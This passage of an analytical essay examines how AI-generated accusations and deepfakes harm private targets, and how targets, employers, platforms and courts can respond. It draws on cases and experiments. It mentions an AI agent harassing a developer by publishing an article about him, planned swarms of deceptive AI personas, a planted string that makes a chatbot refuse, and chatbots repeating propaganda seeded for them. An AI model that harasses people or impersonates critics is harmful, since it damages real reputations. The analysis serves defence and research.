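People know about this case because Shambaugh's reply drew wide attention. If the target had no audience, or never found the article, reporters would have had little to write about. Shambaugh writes, "The next thousand people won't be ready." Archives such as the AI Incident Database, which holds a copy of his first post, also depend on someone publishing a report. Nine months later, the researcher J. Nathan Matias (2026) was still looking for other examples, and asked on the social network Mastodon whether anyone was collecting cases of harassment by AI agents.

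The known cases could make targets seem much more likely to escape serious harm than they are, as some invented figures show. Suppose that agents attack 1,000 people. A hundred of them can answer as well as Shambaugh did, and 60 of those escape serious harm. Of the other 900, only 90 do, so 15 per cent of all targets escape serious harm. If reporters hear about half of the first group and one in 90 of the second, regardless of outcome, they will know of 60 cases. In 31 of those, or 52 per cent, the target will have escaped serious harm.

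The bias can also run the other way, because serious harm leads to lawsuits, while people who lose nothing seldom sue and accusations that everybody ignores don't make the news. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google over false statements that its AI tools allegedly generated. *When AI defames, is a human to blame?* (Satterfield, 2026) covers a University of Tennessee coach's defamation case over AI-generated content.

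Shambaugh's reply may also have enlarged the audience for the attack. He saw little reason to expect in advance that the article would go viral. Suppose that 1,000 people would have read it if he had kept quiet, and half would have believed it. If his reply raised the audience to 20,000 and a tenth of them sided with the agent, believers would have risen from 500 to 2,000. In the containment model, *c*, the share of later views that the rebuttal prevents, would be negative. Nobody knows the real figures. The reply did ensure that people who look him up later can find his side, which a target who stays silent gives up.

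### More accusations for the same number of defenders

The containment formula describes a single attack, so it does not include the cost of making one. When attacks cost less to make, there are more of them, and the people who answer them have less attention for each.

The best measurement of AI's effect on volume comes from propaganda. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) examined DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet as part of a Russian influence operation. The operators first copied articles from other sites almost word for word. On 20 September 2023 they began using a language model to rewrite them, a date the team could identify because some articles still contained remarks by the model. Daily output then rose to 2.4 times its level in the site's busier earlier months, and readers in a survey experiment found the new articles about as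 persuasive as the old ones. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that something else in the operation may have changed at the same time.

Most of this output was slanted news, which probably served to make the site look genuine. The site helped spread only about a dozen wholly invented stories. One accused Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, of buying luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media. The AI-generated text may therefore have raised *b*, the share of viewers who believe an accusation, more than it raised the number of accusations.

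AI may also bring in new attackers. C. Shawn Eib, head of investigations at the disinformation-detection company Alethea, told Axios (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025) that lower costs allow many more firms to sell influence services. This is his impression rather than a count, and his company sells protection against the threat he describes.

If accusations rose 2.4 times and the number of people checking them stayed the same, each accusation would get about 42 per cent of the attention it gets now. Rebuttals would come later and reach fewer people. Suppose that, from the model's starting case, the share of viewers who see the falsehood before the rebuttal (*f*) rises from 0.8 to 0.9, and the share of those early viewers whom the rebuttal later reaches (*r*) halves to 0.05. Containment then falls from 950 people to about 490.

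Attackers can also deliberately use up that attention. RSN's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* describes Operation Overload, whose operators email examples of their own fakes to hundreds of newsrooms and fact-checking organisations and ask them to investigate. These requests take time away from other cases, and an outlet that publishes a debunking gives the fake more publicity.

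A target's friends are in a better position than fact-checkers here because they have only one person to defend. Attacks on strangers do not distract a teacher's colleagues, who would tire only if somebody attacked that teacher repeatedly.

### Many versions of one accusation

AI can produce in seconds the kind of variants that Facebook users once wrote by hand. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT rephrase posts about the 2020 election and COVID-19 that two American disinformation campaigns had spread word for word. The vocabulary became 44 per cent more varied, while the meaning stayed almost the same. Leading AI-text detectors failed to recognise the rephrased posts as AI-written.

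This undermines one of the model's more generous assumptions, that every late viewer who sees the falsehood also sees the rebuttal. In the starting case, the rebuttal cuts the number of believers among late viewers from 1,000 to 250. If ten versions share the late audience equally and only one carries the rebuttal, that version leaves 25 believers and the other nine leave 900. Containment falls from 950 to 275, most of it among early viewers whom the rebuttal reached in some other way.

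Community Notes can show the same note on other posts that use the same image or video, but a new clip with new words needs its own note and ratings. A rebuttal that describes the whole attack should stay useful longer. For example, parents who have heard that a forger is targeting their principal can use that to judge a second recording, whatever it contains.

### Witnesses who do not exist

One person can now use AI to fabricate criticism that seems to come from many people. In an operation that OpenAI named "Sneer Review", Chinese operatives used ChatGPT to write critical comments about a Taiwanese game in which players try to defeat the Chinese Communist Party. They then used it to write a long article claiming that the game had met "widespread backlash", according to The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025). Someone could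 use the same method against a private individual, such as an accountant or a teacher.

People believe gossip more readily when it comes from several independent sources, so invented witnesses should raise *b* and lower *p*, the share of believers whom a rebuttal persuades. If *b* rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and *p* falls from 0.5 to 0.4, 4,968 people still believe the falsehood after the rebuttal, compared with 4,050 in the starting case. Containment rises slightly, from 950 to 1,032, because there are more believers to win back, but the target is still worse off.

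Such repetition has a smaller measured effect than the warnings suggest. Dash and colleagues showed 1,200 people either the identical posts, the reworded ones or unrelated ones. Those who saw the reworded posts thought more people agreed with the campaign's general claim, while the identical posts did not clearly have this effect. But those who saw the reworded posts were not significantly more likely to believe the claims themselves, and on most measures the reworded and identical posts had about the same effect.

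These participants already doubted the claims, which were years old and widely disputed. Repetition affects people most when they have no idea whether something is true, and people who knew less about the topic showed a larger rise in perceived agreement. People who read a new accusation against a stranger know little about the subject and can't tell whether the accusation is true, so the experiment may understate the danger to a private person.

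*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible attack by thousands of AI personas with lasting identities and memories, which would adapt to the target's responses and look like spontaneous critics. The personas would abuse politicians, journalists and academics "and their networks", and targets might withdraw from public life before anyone established that the critics were fake. In the containment model, attacks on the network would reduce *r*, because friends who expect abuse are less likely to speak. At Pikesville, harassing emails kept the head of the principal's union away from a school board meeting. Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional and say which trends they consider documented.

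Invented witnesses fool strangers most easily, because people inside an office or a school can ask who the witness is. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper about Africa, concludes that effective operations still depend on people embedded in local networks, so mixed teams of humans and AI are more likely than fully automatic ones. The Pikesville attack likewise relied on people inside the school as well as a cloned voice.

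The false witness can also appear on video. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) gave 1,250 British participants a written account of an invented hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake in which a woman says she saw a local politician at the wheel. Some of these viewers first read a warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and was probably false. The warning lowered their ratings of the politician's guilt, but they still gave higher ratings than people who had not seen the video.

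The team also gave the witness either a British or an Indian accent, and expected prejudice against foreign accents to make the Indian one less persuasive. It was more persuasive, perhaps because British listeners more easily notice an artificial voice's flaws in an accent they know well. A fake witness is harder for a target to rebut than a cloned confession. It does not use the politician's own face or voice, so he cannot point to mistakes in them.

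### Messages that the target never sees

The target and their friends can at least answer a public attack. Shambaugh worries about a private accusation sent straight to a target's family with an AI-generated picture. Such a message may reach only a few people, so *N* is small, but they can all belong to the deciding audience. If the target never learns of the message, no rebuttal appears, and containment is zero.

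Community Notes does not cover email, and colleagues cannot contradict a message they have not seen. Correcting the lie then depends on whether recipients ask the target about it. Suppose someone emails the faked recording of Nadia, the invented accountant, to 100 of her clients, and 50 believe it. If 20 of the believers ask her and half of those accept her answer, 40 still believe it. If all 50 ask and half accept her answer, 25 still believe it. Clients who have worked with her for years may find her more convincing than strangers would, so her *p* could be well above one half. However, an employer with a hundred other applications has little reason to ask an applicant about such a message.

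Researchers can count articles on a website and posts on a platform, but they cannot see most private messages. The evidence on volume therefore leaves out most attacks sent privately, which the target's network is least able to answer. The Pikesville recording was first sent in a private email, and the public heard it only because a recipient passed it on.

### When the reader is a machine

Employers increasingly use software to review job applications, and that software may find an attack on an applicant without the rebuttal. Shambaugh wondered whether a chatbot reviewing his application would find the agent's article. His own blog nearly caused this problem, because it blocked AI programs from reading his rebuttal while the agent's article was on a public website. He had tried and failed to switch off the block. He suspects that it led to the invented quotations in Ars Technica, which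 would mean that an AI tool made them up when it could not open his rebuttal.

When he asked several chatbots to research his case, their safety filters often stopped the conversation. A commenter on his blog suggested the simpler explanation that people had covered the agent's pages with a string that makes Anthropic's Claude refuse to continue. A refusal prevents a false summary of the target, but it also keeps the person asking from seeing the rebuttal.

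Timing matters much less for these readers, because most automated searches for a person's name will happen months or years later, when the rebuttal already exists. For them *f* is close to zero, and the result depends on whether the software finds the rebuttal and gives it weight. Suppose 100 future employers use such a tool and half would believe the accusation on its own. If the tool reports only the accusation, 50 believe it, but if it also reports the rebuttal and that persuades half of them, 25 do.

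News outlets covered Shambaugh's case, so a search returns plenty of material that supports him. For most private people, the accusation might be the only detailed page with their name on it.

Chatbots repeat falsehoods that they find online. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) audited ten leading AI tools in *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* and found that they repeated false claims from Pravda, a pro-Kremlin network, 33 per cent of the time. Schroeder and colleagues note that the network duplicates its articles across hundreds of domains and attracts few human visitors, which suggests that its operators write mainly for the programs that gather text for AI systems. The audited tools date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better. But the audit covered claims about public affairs, for which contrary reports exist, whereas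 a false claim about a private person, such as an accountant, may have nothing to contradict it.

### Reasons to expect less harm

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that fears about generative AI and elections are overblown because cheap production does not win attention, and people who do notice the content rarely change their minds much. Their evidence is mostly from carefully measured professional persuasion. An analysis of 40 field experiments found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on how Americans vote in general elections. In ordinary advertising, spending 1 per cent more typically raises sales by about 0.1 per cent. The Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016, which Schroeder and colleagues cite, had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content.

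The 2024 elections also went better than many people had predicted. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* says that up to 20,000 New Hampshire voters received calls in a cloned voice of President Biden, but reports that the Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI changed election results. This is weaker evidence than the field experiments, since a small effect would be hard to detect. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* says the early alarm rested on very little evidence and that researchers still understand the impact poorly.

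Limited attention probably protects many private people from strangers. Most accusations against an unknown teacher would go unnoticed on a public platform, as the agent's article might have. But this argument applies only partly to private people, because a political campaign has to move thousands of voters who already have party loyalties and know the candidates. An attacker may need to persuade only one head teacher or hiring manager, who may know nothing else about the target, and an email will reach that person without having to compete for attention. The field experiments did not test anything like this.

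Another reason for optimism is that audiences may learn to discount what they see. Clark and Lewandowsky's deepfake experiments offer a small test of this. Some participants received only a general warning that deepfakes exist, while others were told that the video they were about to watch was a deepfake, including some whose video was genuine. All participants rated the guilt of the man in the video, who seemed to admit taking a bribe, from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". The table gives the average ratings from the second experiment.

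| Warning | Genuine video | Deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.18 | 2.14 |
| Deepfakes exist | 1.49 | 0.73 |
| This video is a deepfake | 1.29 | 0.62 |

The general warning reduced the deepfake's effect about as much as the specific one did, but it also made people less sure about the genuine confession. People who had the general warning rated the deepfake no more likely to be fake than unwarned people did. Every group that saw the deepfake still rated the man guiltier than did people who watched a version with the incriminating words drowned out, whose average rating was −0.29. Each group had only about 40 people, so the figures are rough. Clark and Lewandowsky warned participants just before they watched, and everyday awareness of AI may have less effect.

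This discounting also adds to the liar's dividend, and it could hurt an honest target by making viewers distrust a recorded rebuttal.

Many people who use AI for propaganda do not hide it. A second study, *Generative Propaganda*, based on interviews in Taiwan and India, found that deception was neither the main purpose nor the main effect of AI's use. Indian creators often made the AI obvious to reduce their legal and reputational risks. This supports Simon and Altay's doubts about an epidemic of convincing fakes, though interviews cannot show how common each use is. An obvious fake can still humiliate its target, and pointing out that the picture is fake does not help when nobody thought it was real.

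Defenders also have cheap tools. When Shambaugh asked for help analysing the agent's activity, a reader, Robert Lehmann, sent him a spreadsheet showing how to do it, and Shambaugh used it to build the 59-hour record. AI programs that draft Community Notes have done well in tests. But the detectors that Dash and colleagues tried failed on reworded posts, and nobody has measured whether better tools help a rebuttal reach more of an individual target's audience.

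Schroeder and colleagues doubt that friendly AI personas could cancel out hostile ones. Platforms often reward outrage more than patient explanation, and an honest defender cannot invent witnesses. Cheaper AI tools can help a target's friends write messages faster, but each friend can still honestly speak only as one person.

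## What a target, their colleagues, employers and platforms can do

Friends cannot publish as much as an attacker can, but they can choose whom to speak to first. Employers and platforms have options that friends lack. Researchers have directly tested only a few of these measures. The evidence for the rest comes from experiments on slightly different questions or from how particular attacks unfolded.

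### The mayor of College Park

On 6 September 2026, somebody using the name "Webster Wallace" posted two pictures side by side on a Facebook page about College Park, a city of about 14,000 people near Atlanta, Georgia. Both showed the mayor, Bianca Motley Broom, with a man in a resort bar during a council retreat in January. They were talking in one picture and kissing in the other. Motley Broom, who has been married to another man for more than 13 years, said the picture of them talking seemed authentic and the one of them kissing was an AI fake, as Williams reported in *AI deepfake accusation in College Park part of national trend, experts say* (2026).

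Brian Magerko, a professor of digital media at Georgia Tech, told the newspaper he was "99.99999%" certain that the kiss was fake, because everyone and everything else in the two pictures was in exactly the same position. Arun Rai, an AI researcher at Georgia State University, thought only a forensic examination could settle the question, but said that pairing a real photo with a questionable one was "a classic setup".

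The picture appeared during an old feud between the mayor and the council. The council had restricted her part in its debates, and she had sued the city and lost. When the image came up at a council meeting, much of the discussion was about who was behind the anonymous post. One council member told Williams that people had wrongly accused her. She had been in the bar that evening with other city officials, so some of the people who could best say what had happened there were on bad terms with the mayor.

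### Reaching people before the rumour does

Most rebuttals arrive after most of the audience has heard the falsehood. A target can't reach a public platform's audience before the clip does, but they may still be the first to tell their manager, closest colleagues and main clients about it. Nadia, the invented accountant, could call them to say that someone is sharing a fake recording in which she seems to admit stealing, and that she has asked an expert to examine it.

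The direct evidence for this is modest. The University of Vienna's *BledCom 2018* summarises research in which viewers reacted more negatively to allegations against a brand when the allegations surprised them. The researchers suggest warning people when bad coverage is on its way. Psychologists have also found that an explicit warning at the outset reduces the continued influence effect but doesn't remove it, according to a review of the evidence by Greitemeyer and Sagioglou (2015), in *Does Exonerating an Accused Researcher Restore the Researcher's Credibility?*

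Correcting a false claim may spread it to people who would never have heard it. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, tested this in three experiments with 1,718 people. They used true and false claims so obscure that hardly anyone would know them. Some participants saw a false claim only in a post that repeated it with the word "FALSE" and a red cross. The researchers questioned them a week later, when people tend to have forgotten the correction but may still find the claim familiar. Overall, these participants were no more misled than people who had seen neither the claim nor the correction.

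That is reassuring about belief, but the claims were trivia, such as whether Scotland's national animal is the unicorn, and few people have strong feelings about those. An accusation can also leave a bad impression on people who don't believe it. In *Rape Rumors*, participants read headlines and short articles about a college they did not know. Reports denying a rumour that sexual assaults were increasing left them more worried than the control conditions did, though less worried than reports stating the increase as fact.

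Experiments by Cohen and colleagues with invented candidates give a rough idea of the damage an accusation does: 1.29 standard deviations if it goes unanswered and 0.39 if it is refuted. If Nadia tells a client who has heard nothing, she may lose about 0.39 with that client. If she says nothing, her expected loss is 1.29 times the chance that the client hears the accusation elsewhere and never hears an answer. She should therefore tell the client only if that chance is above about 30 per cent (0.39/1.29).

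Suppose ten of her 200 clients have heard the recording and the other 190 never will. She would lose about six times as much goodwill by writing to all 200 as by staying silent. If she answered only the ten, she would lose less than a third as much as she would by staying silent.

The 30 per cent could be too high, because the harm from a refuted accusation partly fades. Mickelberg and colleagues mostly found no harm, in which case telling everyone would do none. But the figure could also be too low, because Nadia's clients would have only her word that the accusation is false.

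### Denying it in public

A public denial also reaches people who had not heard the accusation, and experiments have produced conflicting results on how much it helps. In *Why Politicians Won't Apologize*, Hamrak, Simonovits and colleagues gave more than 10,000 American adults news stories about a fictional congressman in a sex scandal. Some read that he denied it and others that he apologised. Denial worked better in every version. On a 100-point scale, support for his resignation was 5.5 points lower after a denial than after an apology when he was accused of an affair, and 18.6 points lower when he was accused of rape.

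When participants then saw evidence that he had lied, their support for his resignation was only about one point higher than among people who had seen the evidence but no denial. A guilty politician therefore risks almost nothing by denying an accusation, which makes it easier to benefit from the liar's dividend.

The affair version is closest to College Park, and the evidence on affairs conflicts. Rusnak, who also worked on the American study, ran a similar experiment for a student thesis with 1,173 Slovak voters recruited through Facebook advertisements. Denying an affair lowered the politician's approval by an estimated 10 points, while denying domestic violence raised it by 8.7. Perhaps some voters thought the denial of the affair was a lie and minded that more than the affair itself.

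Motley Broom had little to gain by staying silent, because the image was already on a city Facebook page and had come up in the council chamber. Her response in the newspaper spread the story to readers across Atlanta, but they can't vote in College Park.

### Who should speak, and what they should say

Friends' praise circulates mainly among people who already like the target, so one defender whom the doubters trust may help as much as several more friends. Drew Margolin's Twitter study of friends and strangers supports this. *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online* reports an experiment in which a social connection made people more likely to respond to a correction from someone who shared their politics, but its effect across party lines was unclear. The support is moderate because people can respond to a correction without believing it. At College Park, the most persuasive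 witness would have been an opponent of the mayor who had been in the bar.

A correction should say what actually happened, which a bare denial leaves out. Nyhan and Reifler (2021) list common faults in corrections: they come from sources the audience distrusts, they leave the wrong explanation of an event in place, and they deny the false claim instead of stating the true one. "She did not kiss him" has the last two faults. Saying "She was talking to him in a resort bar in January, and somebody altered the photograph" avoids both. In the experiments with political candidates, explanations of this kind still left some damage.

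Guessing who the culprit is is dangerous. The Pikesville police had evidence when they named one, but at College Park, speculation about the anonymous account led a second person to say she had been falsely accused.

A target can best avoid guessing by saving material on the first day, before anyone deletes it. The bystanders' matching positions could be seen only because the poster put the original photograph beside the fake. Most attackers will not post the original, so the target should search their own photographs, videos and voice messages for whatever the forger might have used. They should also save the web address and time of each post, and ask the earliest recipients to keep the original file, because a copy that has passed through several apps may lose details an analyst needs. This advice is based on cases such as Pikesville, where editing had weakened the forensic evidence, rather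 than on experiments.

Some evidence is less useful than it looks. The Pikesville principal's union also had him take a polygraph test, according to Banerji (2024), in *Deepfakes Expose Public School Employees to New Threats*. The union said the result supported him and gave it to the police. Even apart from doubts about the polygraph's accuracy, outsiders had reason to discount the result because the union was unlikely to publish a failed test.

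### What employers can do

An employer's first announcement may reach people who had not heard the accusation, and it signals how seriously to take it. Since words like "allegedly" seem to offer the accused little protection, the employer could more safely say that it has received a recording, that nobody has yet established whether it is genuine, and when it will next give an update. It would describe the contents only as much as necessary. The evidence for this approach is indirect.

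The evidence for publishing the result is stronger. In the first of two studies, Greitemeyer and Sagioglou told some of 185 participants that a university ethics committee had demanded the retraction of a psychologist's article. On a scale from −5 to +5, one group rated him −0.16 after reading the accusation and 1.85 after learning that it was false, about the same as people who had never heard it (1.63). Participants who heard only the accusation stayed at −0.28. A second study, with 358 people and an invented case, also found that exoneration restored the researcher's standing.

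The exoneration in the first study was false, because the article really had been retracted for unreliable data, as the researchers told participants at the end. People believed the exoneration because an institution seemed to stand behind it, so it would have worked as well for a guilty man. An employer can clear an innocent employee convincingly only while people trust its inquiries.

In these studies, the clearance also came minutes after the accusation, and everyone in the exoneration group read both. An employer can send a clearance to everyone who received its first announcement, because it still has their addresses. It can shorten the delay by reporting its findings in stages. Whether a recording is genuine is a narrower question than who made it and with what software, so an employer that answers it separately can clear someone weeks or months earlier.

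Tracey Diamond, an employment lawyer in Philadelphia, says workplace investigators should look for corroboration as they always have (Dunham, 2026, *AI deepfakes are testing HR's ability to spot fake evidence*). If an employee produces a harassing text message, they should check whether it is on both people's phones, look through deleted files, and bring in outside experts when someone's job is at stake. Diamond is not yet seeing many fakes but has come across falsified messages in one investigation.

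When the evidence is a secret recording, there is no second phone to check. The closest alternatives are to question the other person in the conversation, compare both people's diaries, and examine the device that supposedly made the recording. In Pikesville the other person was Kathy Albert, though an investigator would have had to consider that she might have her own reasons to deny the conversation.

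Managers should not rely on their own eyes and ears to spot fakes. Dunham reports that when the identity-verification company iProov tested 2,000 consumers in Britain and the United States, only 0.1 per cent correctly identified every real and fake sample. The test was demanding, since one mistake was enough to fail, and iProov sells detection tools. Lists of telltale signs also go out of date quickly. In 2024 a lawyer for school districts suggested to Banerji that each school have an expert who knows to look for signs such as six-fingered hands, but image generators have improved a great deal since then.

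Diamond adds that the law protects an employer who reaches the wrong conclusion after a prompt, thorough and reasonable inquiry. That gives employers a good reason to investigate properly, but it doesn't help an employee who loses a job because a fake fooled a careful investigator.

### Notifying people who saw the falsehood

Platforms can find early viewers of a false post whom nobody else can identify. To test whether sending them corrections would work, Avaaz commissioned Ethan Porter of George Washington University and Thomas Wood of Ohio State University. Avaaz's *Correcting the Record* (2020) describes the experiment, in which about 2,000 Americans scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed with up to five false posts among ordinary ones. A second feed then showed some of them corrections to posts they had seen. On average, belief in a false post was 49.4 per cent lower among people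 who also saw its correction than among those who saw only the post.

| False post | Reduction in belief |
|---|---|
| An invented quotation in which Donald Trump calls Republicans the dumbest voters | 61.5% |
| A story blaming illegal immigrants for measles outbreaks | 50.7% |
| A doctored magazine cover calling Greta Thunberg the highest-paid activist | 50.0% |
| A photograph of a Somali soldier, captioned as the congresswoman Ilhan Omar | 42.4% |
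| A claim that 5G installers need protective suits | 42.0% |

Three of the five posts attacked a named person, and corrections worked about as well on those as on the other two. The average effect is also close to the containment model's assumption that a rebuttal persuades half of the believers who see it. This average already allows for inattention, because participants could scroll past the corrections.

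In a second experiment, putting the correction above a blurred copy of the false post also improved accuracy, according to George Washington University's *Corrections On Facebook News Feed Reduces Misinformation* (2022). The *Journal of Politics* published the research, which Avaaz funded. The simulated feed did not include participants' real friends, who might have defended the falsehood or reinforced the correction.

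The timing of the corrections was the most artificial feature. Participants saw them almost at once, as the Knight Foundation's *Facebook's responsibility* (2020) acknowledges, while Avaaz says fact-checkers can take from two days to two weeks. The Knight Foundation article proposes putting a fact-check at the top of the feed the next time someone logs in. More than half of the people who tried Avaaz's design did not believe the corrections, because they had never heard of Facebook issuing any. All five posts were also about public matters, which a fact-checker can investigate.

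Platforms already send weaker versions of these notices. Social Media Today reported that in 2020 Facebook began telling people that it had removed a false COVID-19 post they had liked, commented on or shared. *Meta Expands Community Notes With Alerts on Corrected Posts* (Adiele, 2025) reports that Meta now alerts people who liked, shared or commented on a post that later receives a Community Note. X sends its alerts only after a note has been visible for 24 hours. The median helpful note appears about 15 hours after the post, so a typical alert would arrive about 39 hours after the post. Elon Musk has promised to send direct messages instead, which people may find harder to ignore, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*.

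None of these alerts would reach a parent who played the Pikesville clip, believed it and said nothing. Platforms can go further when they want to. Facebook's staff wrote messages debunking rumours about the company and showed them to users who had shared those rumours, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Avaaz.

Even Avaaz's proposal would not cover most private people. It would apply once independent fact-checkers had found a post false and a significant number of people, such as 10,000, had seen it. An accusation that circulated only among the families of a 900-pupil school would not qualify. A threshold based on the share of a community that saw the post would suit such cases better, but somebody would still have to establish that the accusation was false.

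### Removal, and the Take It Down Act

Removing a post protects people who haven't seen it yet, but it doesn't help those who have unless the platform also tells them why it was removed. American law now requires platforms to remove one kind of fake. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images without the subject's consent, whether the images are authentic or synthetic, according to *Take It Down Act*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the removal rules, says that since 19 May 2026 platforms must also give people a way to report such images, and must remove them and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request (FTC, 2026).

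The Take It Down Act applies broadly to websites, apps and online services where users post content, and a platform that breaks it faces a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to the law firm Orrick's guide *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has opened a website for complaints and advises platforms to give each removal request a tracking number, according to its *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026). It has also warned 12 sites that offer to "nudify" photographs, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites to comply* (2026).

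The 48 hours begin when the victim makes the request, so the victim has to find the image first, and by then a viral post may already have reached most of its audience. The rule about copies should help more, because the victim does not have to report every identical upload. But a forger can produce an edited version, which is not identical, in seconds.

Neither of the attacks on local officials would have qualified. The Pikesville clip was an audio recording of insults. The College Park picture shows two clothed people kissing, and Rhone (2026) concludes in the newspaper column *Nonsexual deepfake images should have real consequences under Georgia law* that existing AI laws probably do not cover it. Georgia's legislators considered a broader law on AI in political campaigns this year but did not pass it because of free speech concerns.

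There is also a practical reason to limit the 48-hour rule to intimate images. A platform that receives a request about such an image has to determine whether the person consented to its publication, but not whether it is fake, since the law covers both real and fake images. Consent is irrelevant to a recording of a principal insulting his pupils, because people who do wrong seldom agree to the publication of the evidence. The platform would have to determine whether the recording is genuine. Extending the rule to such recordings would require platforms to settle in two days a question that took the Baltimore County police more than three months.

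### Removing accusations that are true

Suppose people dispute 1,000 damaging recordings, of which 100 are fake, and a platform uses a detector that correctly identifies 90% of the fakes and 90% of the genuine recordings. The platform would remove 90 fakes and 90 genuine recordings, perhaps including some made by harassed employees or insulted pupils. Removing whatever the accused person called fake would be worse, because guilty people have a strong reason to call genuine recordings fake. Fining platforms for leaving fakes up, but not for deleting genuine recordings, would encourage them to remove recordings on request.

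If the accusation is true, a label or a temporary limit on recommendations does less harm than removal, because the recording stays available. A label such as "The school has not confirmed that this recording is genuine" is accurate whether the recording is real or fake. However, *Social corrections act as a double-edged sword* found that wrongly disputing true news lowers belief in it. A platform could show the dispute alongside the recording, then remove the recording if an employer, a court or the police found it false. The target would still suffer during the wait, which is the strongest argument for faster inquiries.

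### Records of where a file came from

Some cameras and editing programs can attach a provenance record to a file. The record is a digitally signed statement of what device or program made the file and how it was edited afterwards. Altering the file without updating the record breaks the signature. These records help people prove that something is genuine, such as a reporter with a photograph or an employee with a recording of a manager's threats. They would also make it harder for a guilty manager to claim that the recording was made with AI.

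A provenance record helps a target much less, because nobody can produce a record of a conversation that never took place. A forger leaves the record off, and a missing record proves little while most genuine files lack one. Suppose half of all damaging recordings are fake and no fake carries a valid record. If 5 per cent of genuine recordings carry one, a recording without one is still 49 per cent likely to be genuine. If 90 per cent carry one, the figure falls to 9 per cent. Even then, a screenshot or a re-recording would lose the record, and a frightened whistleblower might remove it to hide which phone made the recording.

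For now, targets would benefit mainly from records attached to their own material. A signed, dated original of the bar photograph would have let the mayor show what the forger started from.

### What courts can deliver, and when

Defamation law usually puts the burden of proof on the victim, who may have to pay experts to show that the voice or face is not theirs. The lawyer Adam Blaylock told Banerji that a principal who has not been fired or demoted would struggle to prove damages. An employer who stands by the target therefore weakens the target's claim for money. In the United States, a public official must also show that whoever published the accusation knew it was false or recklessly ignored the truth. Motley Broom has said she is considering legal action, but Rhone points out that she would first have to establish who made the image and what they intended.

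The Pikesville cases show how slowly remedies can come even when the police identify the forger.

| Event | Time after the clip appeared |
|---|---|
| The police confirm the fake and arrest Darien | 99 days |
| Eiswert sues the school district and others | almost 12 months |
| Darien enters his plea and receives four months in jail | 15 months |
| The district settles with Eiswert | about 21 months |
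| Albert files her lawsuit | more than 28 months |

Eiswert's suit alleged defamation and negligence in hiring and supervising staff, K-12 Dive reported. The confidential settlement may have compensated him, but it did little to rebut the fabrication.

The criminal case did more for his reputation, mainly through the investigation and arrest. Police could search a suspect's phone, which no friend or employer can do, and the announcement of the arrest was the clearest public statement that the recording was fake. The sentence mattered less, though Scott Shellenberger, the county's chief prosecutor, complained at the time about the six-month maximum. The principal of another Maryland school told Banerji she was "ecstatic" that the police had traced the recording, and hoped that forgers would now expect to be caught. But police can trace forgers only if they leave a trail, as Darien did.

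The cost of going to court deters some targets. Sabrina Javellana, a young city commissioner in Florida, spent months fighting AI-manipulated images of herself, and in 2022 she testified for one of the country's first laws against pornographic deepfakes. After the law passed, she considered taking the perpetrators to court, but the likely expense overwhelmed her, and she left politics, according to Rhone.
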